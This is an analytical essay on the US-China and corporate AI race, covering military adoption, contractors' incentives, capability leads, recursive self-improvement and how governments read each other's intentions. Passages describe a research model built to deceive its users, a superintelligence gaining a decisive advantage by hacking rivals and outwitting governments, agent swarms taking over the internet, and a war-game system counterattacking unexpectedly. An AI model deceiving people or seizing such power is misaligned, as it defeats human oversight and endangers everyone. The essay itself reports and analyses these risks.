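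Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in the Iran campaign. Maven helped to generate thousands of targets in the opening weeks, according to The New York Times, and the head of Central Command partly credited "advanced A.I. tools" for the pace. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, conclude that AI is now central to American warfighting.

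Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks such claims may be overstated. She told the newspaper that much of the American advantage came from the amount of data and the skill of the people using it, and she suspects that China already has something similar. If she is right, the side that adopts ordinary AI best will win, which is the "adoption competition" Scharre described.

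According to a Stars and Stripes (2025) opinion piece, the Pentagon already understands AI's importance, and the question is whether it is moving fast enough to give operators something they trust and use in combat. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who helped to run Maven, has discussed a "US-China AGI race" on the podcast The Trajectory. He argues that the country that adopts AI most thoroughly in daily life, industry and government will win, and that blocking a rival matters less.

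Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, rejects the comparison with an arms race. He told The New York Times that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, "and we don't talk about an electricity arms ..."

Military writing about AGI itself is less common. One example, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, predicts AGI within a decade or sooner. It argues that the "Free World" must win the race to AGI and, unlike most discussions of winning, that it must also avert the existential risks any winner would still face if it went on to build superintelligence.

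Hegseth and an alarmed AI researcher who both say there is a race are therefore mostly talking about different things. Hegseth's statements about targeting software do not corroborate Coxon's fear of self-improving superintelligence. The two races are connected in one way, because an army that insists on the newest commercial models within 30 days gives their developers another reason to release new ones quickly.

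### What contractors say, and what they sell

The Californian company Anduril makes self-flying combat drones and AI-equipped sensor towers. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said in February 2026 that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI weapons as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". He argues that if each side knows what the other's machines can do, neither will risk a major war.

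Luckey's argument depends on both sides keeping control of their weapons in a crisis. The New York Times contrasts it with a RAND war game in which a system run by the United States and Japan responded to a North Korean missile launch with an unexpected counterattack. Nuclear deterrence has also worked partly because each side can count the other's missiles and has a fair idea of what they would do, whereas nobody can judge the quality of a drone's software by watching it on parade.

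Anduril's production of its Fury drone is one of the clearer cases of a contractor responding to a rival. The Air Force chose Fury for its combat-drone programme in April 2024. In September 2025 China paraded several drones designed to fly into battle alongside fighter jets. Three American officials said the Pentagon concluded that its own programme was behind, and officials pressed defence companies to do more. The parade did not prompt Fury's creation, but it may have hurried production, which began at a factory in Ohio in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap.

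Palantir now sells Maven to the armed forces as a software platform. In a July 2023 New York Times essay, its chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that America's adversaries would not pause to debate whether to build military AI, and that American engineers should not hold back.

Alexandr Wang made the same case when he ran Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI developers and worked for the Pentagon. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". In an accompanying letter, Wang warned of China's growing capabilities and set out a five-point plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

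Smaller suppliers have adopted Hegseth's language. Six weeks after he signed his memorandum, the military software company Onebrief published an article by Ondrejka (2026), *In Modern Conflict, Speed Wins. AI Will Help America Win That Race*. The law firm Holland & Knight's alert, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), explains what the new policy would mean for contractors.

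Tyler Saltsman, the head of the defence supplier EdgeRunner AI, is an exception. He told an interviewer that superintelligence would be "more dangerous than nuclear weapons, full stop", and that he disagreed with developers who were marching towards it, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. Saltsman has a commercial interest too, because EdgeRunner's small models, which run on a soldier's own device without an internet connection, compete with the large general models he warns about.

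### How AI developers became defence suppliers

In 2018 pressure from Google's staff led the company to leave a Pentagon project, but by the end of 2025 the Pentagon was giving its own staff a version of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

OpenAI, which had already dropped its blanket ban on military uses, announced a partnership with Anduril at the end of 2024. In February 2025 Google, which had once left military work on ethical grounds, removed from its principles the promise not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change in a blog post. They cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it.

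In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a one-year contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for combat and administration, the Greek outlet LiFO reported in *ΗΠΑ*. Altman had said in April that the company wanted to take part in national security work and was proud to do so. Anthropic, Google and xAI received Pentagon contracts the next month, and Anthropic's was also worth up to $200 million. In December Hegseth launched GenAI.mil with Gemini, and the department later added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

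These developers also compete with each other for military work. In late February 2026 Trump told the government to stop working with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That same week OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman told staff it was a "complex, but right decision" with very bad publicity in the short term, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Looking at Contract With NATO* (2026). A developer that sets limits can evidently lose a customer to a rival within days, although OpenAI said it had also secured limits on domestic surveillance.

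OpenAI was by then also considering a contract for NATO's unclassified networks. On 17 November 2026 it announced it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models. NATO staff use them to review software, investigate suspicious activity, and find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. In a statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, OpenAI said the alliance has used up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in a month.

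This work is defensive and much less contentious than choosing targets. Even so, Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's communications and information agency, said the models would help defenders "stay ahead of adversaries" and enhance the alliance's "operational advantage".

### Officers and officials who fear the race

Shanahan, who retired in 2020, told The New York Times that the race he had helped to start kept him up at night. He sees a risk of "an escalatory spiral" in which each side suspects the other of hiding something and so fields systems that are "untested, unsafe and unproven".

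Shanahan (2025), in *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, writes that armed forces around the world, led by those of the United States and China, are "racing to fuse AI with autonomy" because what it may one day offer is too important to pass up. He wants the Pentagon to speed up its plans, but he also says that the stakes of failure rise with the pace and that the department must prove its systems work long before it uses them. One of his rules is never to introduce an advanced AI weapon for the first time in combat.

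Shanahan also expects less from winning the race than Hegseth does. Hegseth aims for "Military AI Dominance", while Shanahan thinks every advance in autonomous weapons will provoke a countermeasure, then a response to the countermeasure, and so on, and that the Pentagon should count only on temporary advantages. If he is right, being first is worth less than Hegseth supposes, and there is less reason to skip tests to achieve it.

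Two months before that paper, Shanahan had challenged the "AI arms race" narrative in a podcast (Frazier and Shanahan, 2025, *Scaling Laws*). He has also taken part in unofficial US-Chinese talks on AI, which he discussed in DefenseScoop's *An Inside Look at Track 2 AI Meetings*.

Shanahan's fears differ from those of Hubinger or Coxon. In comments reprinted by Marcus in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, he is sceptical that the current course of AI will lead to human extinction, though he adds that this may be a failure of his imagination. He worries about people deploying weapons too early, and says that no language model in its present form belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

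Mark Beall, who also worked at the Pentagon, does fear superintelligence. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) describes two races. One is the competition with China for economic and military power, which he thinks the United States must dominate. The other is the race towards AGI and superintelligence, which he calls "humanity against time". He says it cannot be won, "only survived", because nobody knows how to build very advanced AI that people can reliably steer.

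Beall also fears that a war could start before anyone has built such a system. A government that expected to be at a permanent disadvantage if it came second might attack its rival's data centres, sabotage its training runs or assassinate its researchers. He therefore wants a treaty with China on AGI. He also wants tighter controls on exports to China, faster military adoption of AI and a Defense Department "twice as lethal at half the cost".

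It is hard to see how the United States could run the first race at full speed and hold back in the second, because both depend on the same chips, the same companies and increasingly the same models. China would also have trouble telling which race an American data centre was for. Beall's distinction is still useful because it shows that someone can be hawkish about China and also believe that a race to superintelligence would be a disaster for both countries.

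He says that members of Congress, officials of two administrations and people in industry have privately told him that it is too late to stop. He disagrees. If many officials think it is too late, that belief could keep the race going even among people who dislike it. But this is one man's account of his conversations, given in a speech meant to rouse AI safety specialists.

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that the government should test each model for the job it will do. Santomauro (2026) draws on his time in the submarine force to warn against the race in *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses*. Schmidt, who once chaired the national commission, compares frontier AI development to the nuclear arms race in a paper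 with Wang and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, as reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*.

Some retired officers are worried but do not want the race scaled back. In *A retired general's warning*, the retired major general Dees (2026) objects that America cannot fight "the AI arms race" with technology it does not control.

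It is hard to know how many serving officers agree with Shanahan. An officer who publicly contradicted Hegseth's memorandum would risk their career, so officers' silence is poor evidence that they agree with it. Retired officers can speak freely, but those who left years ago may not have seen the latest systems or intelligence.

### Chinese, Russian and European voices

Chinese and Russian leaders also talk about AI in competitive terms. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and Xi Jinping said in 2024 that technology would be the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of technological surprise and a widening gap with the most advanced militaries. Work and Schmidt gave similar warnings about the United States. But when The New York Times asked the Chinese embassy in Washington about military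 AI, a spokesman called for "a prudent and responsible attitude".

An army's purchases are better evidence than its government's statements to foreign reporters. Probasco analysed thousands of procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army and found that it was building systems that mirrored American ones. It was trying, for example, to reproduce the Joint Fires Network, an American programme that links sensors and weapons around the world so that a drone in one place can direct a strike from another. This suggests that Chinese officers study American programmes closely and want equivalents. It does not show whether they are cutting tests to build them sooner.

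European governments are arming quickly, but mainly because of Russia and growing doubt that the United States would protect them, and hardly at all to beat China to a more capable AI model. Germany, France, Italy, Britain and Poland said in February 2026 that they would develop a joint defence against drones, after watching cheap drones transform the war in Ukraine.

### Who gains from talk of a race

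Defence companies have a financial reason to say that the United States is behind. The Pentagon requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, and firms such as Anduril depend on that kind of spending. Some of the people making the case have ties to both government and the technology industry. Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told a conference in March 2026 that "we will win the A.I. race". He had co-founded the conference to bring Silicon Valley and the government together. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board.

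Money from defence contracts explains less about the AI developers' motives. OpenAI's $200 million contract was worth at most 2 per cent of its yearly revenue, which was already above $10 billion when it signed. Goodwill in Washington may matter more to them, because the government decides on export controls, permits for data centres and any future regulation. Transformer argues that AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China because it serves their interests.

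Hegseth's memorandum creates similar incentives inside the Pentagon. He wants officials to measure how much people use each AI system and to base its future funding mainly on that usage and its effect on missions. The chief digital and AI office is to rank projects by speed and impact. Organisers of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. An officer who privately doubts there is a race will still find it easier to get money by acting as though there is one.

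The threat is real, even though defence firms have a commercial motive to stress it. Autonomous drones are killing people in Ukraine, and China can build them in numbers that the United States cannot match. The commercial motive is a stronger reason to doubt claims that outsiders cannot check, such as how far behind the Pentagon's software is, than claims about aircraft that anyone could see in Beijing. Shanahan's warning deserves to be taken seriously because he says he fears a race that he helped to start, and the warning does not serve the interests of the companies that profit from that race.

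## Why being first is thought to matter

Many insiders who fear the race still want to lead it. They expect the leader to earn the most money. Some think the leader could use its AI to speed up its research until nobody could catch up, and might then have power over everyone else. Many also fear that if they hold back, someone less careful will win. A person can hold any of these beliefs without the rest, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

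### Money, chips and staff

The commercial rewards are already large. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier (Anews, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). In February OpenAI forecast that its revenue would pass $280 billion by 2030 and told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by then (Free Malaysia Today, *OpenAI forecasts revenue to surpass US$280bil by 2030*, 2026).

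The usual argument for being first is that the best model attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for the chips and researchers that make the company's next model the best too. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) made this case for selling shares early, arguing that money from the stock market could let Anthropic spend more on computing, research and hiring than rivals that relied on private investors.

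Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors paid $83 a share, or $81.3 billion in all. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, or $86.25 billion with the extra shares its banks were allowed to sell, so which offering was the largest ever depends on whether those extra shares are counted. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at the close at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued.

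Anthropic needs the money mainly for computing. It has disclosed about $895 billion in commitments for data centres and computing capacity, of which about $70 billion is due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. At that pace, it would take in about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the amount due.

A company may not have to be first to get this kind of money. The Tech Portal reports that OpenAI had half of the market for business customers in 2023. By late 2025 it had 25 per cent, while Anthropic, which had launched Claude months after ChatGPT, had 32 per cent.

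Coming second also pays well. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) was close to $50 billion at the end of September 2026, while Anthropic's had reached $65 billion by the end of July. It is uncertain which company is ahead, because they count revenue differently. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports a claim that OpenAI's figure would be $68 billion under a method closer to Anthropic's.

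Some analysts had argued that the first company to list could gain a decisive advantage, because investors might not want two such offerings at once (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). OpenAI did cut the target for its autumn fundraising from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion. But Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) attributes the cut to growing doubts about AI spending in general, and OpenAI was still able to raise money at that valuation.

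A developer can make money from a rival's success. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity over terms that run into 2029, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

### How long leads last

No company has pulled away from the others, though one should have by now if each success made the next much more likely. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026 the leader changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

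These figures are for individual models, so they understate how long companies led. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, but another edition of the index has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 of a point, so the two were practically level.

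Developers outside the leading group are only months behind. Epoch AI found in a separate comparison that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones by about four months. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* also cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the price of processing a given amount of text with AI, at the same level of performance, has fallen from $17 to 50 cents since the end of 2024.

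Still, a short lead is worth a lot while it lasts. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. At Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to many models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers evidently pay much more for the newest models than for slightly older ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third partly because customers disliked some of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

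On this evidence, companies earn the commercial reward only while they stay at or near the front. They therefore have good reason to keep hurrying, but little hope of winning permanently.

Anthropic's spending makes it harder for the company to slow down, because it would owe most of its computing bills even if it delayed a model or business was poor. Its new shareholders constrain it much less. The founders together control a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so they could outvote the shareholders if they wanted a delay.

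### How a small lead could grow

Recursive self-improvement, in which each better AI speeds up the research that produces the next one, is the main reason to think that a future lead might last. A rival a few months behind goes through the same stages, but each time it speeds up, the leader may already be going even faster.

Suppose developer B starts three months after developer A. At first, each makes one month's worth of progress every month. Each time a developer completes another 12 months' worth, its AI doubles its research speed. The table measures progress in months of work at the original speed.

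| Months since A started | A's progress | B's progress | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 18 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 21 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 22.5 | 48 | 30 | 18 |

Suppose A and B are racing to build advanced AI, and B is always three months behind by the calendar. A gets so much more done in those three months that its lead grows from 3 months' worth of work to 18. If this went on, A would make infinite progress by month 24, which is impossible, so something must slow it down. The size of the gap by then is important. Once A slows down, B can catch up, unless A has used its lead to stop it.

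The result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. But each doubling might take twice as much work as the one before, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. A would then do the 24 months' worth of work for the second doubling at double speed, and the 48 months' worth for the third at four times the original speed, so each would take 12 months. B would reach every stage three months after A, and A would never get more than one doubling ahead. Arbel and Tokson raise this diminishing-returns objection.

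Experiments may also limit the process. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for training runs to finish, AI that does everything else instantly will only double the project's speed. A developer with more chips could run more experiments at once, which is one reason computing capacity matters so much to companies that believe in AI self-improvement.

B might also learn from A by hiring its staff or through distillation, which means training B's own model on the answers A's model gives. A can make distillation harder by keeping its best models to itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked what companies would do with models that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such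 models internal and a fifth expected a public release.

The most common reason interviewees gave for secrecy, in 12 interviews, was to protect a competitive advantage. Ten people pointed out that chips serving customers cannot be used for research at the same time. But the need for revenue and investment also came up in ten interviews. The founder of a start-up thought people overestimated how likely secrecy was, because developers have to raise billions every year and holding a model back is expensive. If he is right, commercial competition makes a runaway lead less likely, since companies have to sell the tools that help their rivals catch up.

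### Has self-improvement begun?

Twenty of the 25 researchers in Field and colleagues' study called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The team had invited 182 people and found some of the participants by searching for work on this subject, so the group probably leans towards people who take it seriously. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier developers.

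In September 2026 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned about AI for years, published a paper on the subject with Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic and others. Their willingness to write about it together matters, but their agreement does not replace measurements.

The developers' own measurements are the most striking. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code, Axios reported. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern"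 that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still choose what to work on.

Both companies benefit from appearing to make fast progress, and neither figure measures how much faster research has become. An AI system that writes 80 per cent of the code does not make research five times faster if staff spent most of their time on work other than coding.

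Cunningham and co-authors find that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, which is compatible with the companies' figures. In the version of the example with diminishing returns, AI keeps doubling the speed of research, but each doubling takes as long as the one before, so progress never runs away. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen", though not fully autonomously (Outlook India).

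The short leads in Epoch AI's index are further evidence that no company had a runaway advantage by June 2026. The index covers released models, so it is weaker evidence about private work, where a developer might be further ahead.

Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its share offering that it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", although no current model had crossed it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company admitted it had not always recognised such acceleration promptly. Outsiders would presumably notice it even later than the company.

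The belief that being first matters affects what companies do, even though the evidence for it is incomplete. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats self-improvement as the core of its business plan and claims that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also warns investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School says Anthropic wants investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that its safety work might not keep up.

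### Power over everyone else

If a lead did grow as it does in the table, it might become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead big enough to let its owner dominate the world. A developer with the only superintelligence might break into its rivals' computers, invent weapons that nobody could counter and outwit any government that tried to stop it, possibly before anyone else understood what was happening.

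Companies seldom say they want such power, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* quotes a reference in Anthropic's prospectus to "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings". Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. If he is right, part of this power could arrive well before superintelligence.

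The claim requires a very large lead. A company seven weeks ahead could dominate its rivals only if those weeks were worth years of ordinary progress. It would also need more than software. Factories take time to build, and a country with nuclear missiles on submarines could still threaten to retaliate. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it could not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. People who take the claim seriously reply that a superintelligence might find a way around these obstacles that nobody has thought of, a possibility that no experiment could confirm or rule out in advance.

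Governments might not let a company keep the advantage of being first. In seven of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers suggested that governments might intervene if a developer kept powerful research systems to itself. One scientist at a frontier developer predicted that "the FBI would raid them".

A developer that reached superintelligence first without solving alignment could not control it, and the AI would hold the power instead. Being first is therefore worth much less to a company that has neglected alignment to get there. This seems the most serious objection to racing for power, because it applies even if the rest of the argument for racing is right.

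I would not expect most staff at AI companies to accept the full claim.

 The possibility still carries weight, because someone who thinks it unlikely may nonetheless dread a rival having that much power.

### The fear that someone worse will win

OpenAI began with the fear that Google would build advanced AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known company working towards AGI, in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015.

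OpenAI's founders knew they might be contributing to a race. In its April 2018 charter, the company said it was concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

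A weakness of the promise is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve help. OpenAI was founded because its leaders distrusted the front-runner at the time, so it will not easily trust the next one.

In 2021 Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, WGCU reports. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its strategy as "a calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

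Each founding added a competitor. In 2015 Altman worried about one company, Google. By 2023 Google faced OpenAI and Anthropic, and Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, had started xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have been roughly level since Claude's launch. Every new developer needs chips, staff and customers, and gives the existing ones another reason to hurry. It also strengthens the original premise, because the more companies are at the frontier, the less difference it makes if one stops.

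Defenders answer that without them, Google would still have built large models and would have faced fewer rivals that cared about safety. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's size will help him influence the industry's direction, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Anthropic also hopes that rivals will copy its safety practices if it succeeds, an idea known as the race to the top.

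They also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes how Evan Hubinger was working in 2023 on a version of Claude that would deliberately deceive its users, to find out whether standard training methods would remove the deception. The experiment required a model capable of deceiving people. But the example supports staying close to the frontier more than pushing it forward, because Anthropic could do this research without having the best model in the world. GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch AI's index at the time.

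The defenders' comparison can't be checked because nobody can observe a world without OpenAI or Anthropic. It is more convincing for a company that joins a race already well under way than for one that helps start it. Altman's premise was also weaker in 2015 than it sounds now, because few companies were then trying to build AGI. OpenAI's later success with large language models did much to persuade others to try.

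Anthropic says that stopping on its own would not be enough. In June 2026, Fortune reported that the company backed a pause only if several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions. When its shares began trading in November, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. Keeping that promise might mean letting a rival it trusts less get ahead, which its founders set out to prevent.

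## How the United States and China read each other's intentions

The fear that someone worse will win is harder to check between governments than between companies. Researchers who change companies, as Coxon did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, learn firsthand what a rival is like. American officials have much less evidence when they judge China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that Beijing debates policy in private, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules.

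Guessing at each other's intentions contributes to the security dilemma, in which one government assumes the worst about an ambiguous step and responds, and the other responds in kind. Events between 2017 and 2025 fit this pattern fairly well.

### From China's plan to America's

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Such a plan could come from a government preparing to dominate its rivals or from one that wants a modern economy. By early 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

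The plan should have changed people's minds very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American analyst thought there was a 50 per cent chance that China was racing for supremacy. Suppose also that China would be 90 per cent likely to publish such a plan if it was racing, and 80 per cent likely if it was interested only in growth. After seeing the plan, the analyst should raise the estimated chance of a race only to about 53 per cent, or 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40).

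Many Americans took the plan much more seriously. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race, Transformer reports. Also in 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

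The main American response came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Training a large model takes thousands of such chips, and American companies design most of the best ones, so chips were an obvious place to apply pressure. ChatGPT appeared a month later, and senior officials grew more worried about AGI. They came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whichever country had it first would dominate the other permanently, which would make slowing China down an act of self-defence.

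Beijing is very unlikely to have seen the controls as defensive. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which the United States takes increasingly harsh measures to hold back Chinese AI, and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan. The controls also give China more reason to make its own chips. Chris McGuire, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, says regulation has split the industry in two. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the chips that American companies design, but Chinese companies now have theirs made in China.

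On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 to compete with OpenAI's o1. R1 was at least as ambiguous as the 2017 plan. It could mean that China was catching up, that the chip controls had failed, or that the controls had forced a Chinese company to do more with less computing power. Arbel and Tokson think OpenAI helped DeepSeek a great deal by releasing o1, because it showed rivals that training a model to reason at length worked, so they knew where to direct their efforts.

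On the day R1 came out, Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report basic safety information. David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump was right to scrap an order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 can't have caused a decision made the same day, but Sacks used it to justify that decision afterwards, as people who already believe in a race often do with new evidence.

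In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". It begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan was meant to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction and discourage individual states from passing AI laws. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when it came out. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Those people can now be told that the United States won't wait for them, as Americans who want such rules are already told about China.

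China's government soon summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged capability of its chips, which the company denied. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) predicted that Beijing would bar such chips from government and defence purchases and push harder for self-sufficiency. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that, by September 2025, China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States and Bank of China had announced a trillion yuan of investment.

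This sequence does not prove that each step caused the next. China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, and American companies would have lobbied against regulation whatever China did. Cold War scholars debated the same question about nuclear weapons. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's finding that the United States had not instigated an arms race with the Soviet Union, and Colin Gray's view that countries build weapons for many reasons of their own. Trachtenberg was a senior Pentagon official until 2019 and is not a neutral judge of American conduct, but Gray's point also applies to China's chip industry.

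The United States has also been inconsistent. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China around the time of the Action Plan. Washington later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. A government convinced that AGI would decide the country's survival would be very unlikely to sell its rival chips for building it. The administration allowed the sales partly because Trump's advisers define winning differently from Biden's. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own.

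### Does China want AGI?

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) have all said they hope to build artificial general intelligence. Beijing also has an Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that matches people at everything. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It mainly aims to get AI into industry to boost the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking population. In the People's Daily, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

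Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Most American developers expect to get there by training language models with ever more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says relying entirely on scale would make little sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and share offering, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

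The Chinese government's use of computing power is better evidence of its intentions than its documents, because publishing a document takes almost no effort. Transformer reports no concerted effort to bring China's AI chips together under state control, which a serious national AGI project would probably need. Rendall and colleagues likewise see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. They conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

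But the American government has not taken over its companies' chips either. By this test neither government is racing to AGI, while American companies plainly are. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh draws much the same contrast in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Chinese companies could join that race without an order from Beijing if they had enough chips, and the government might be happy to let them.

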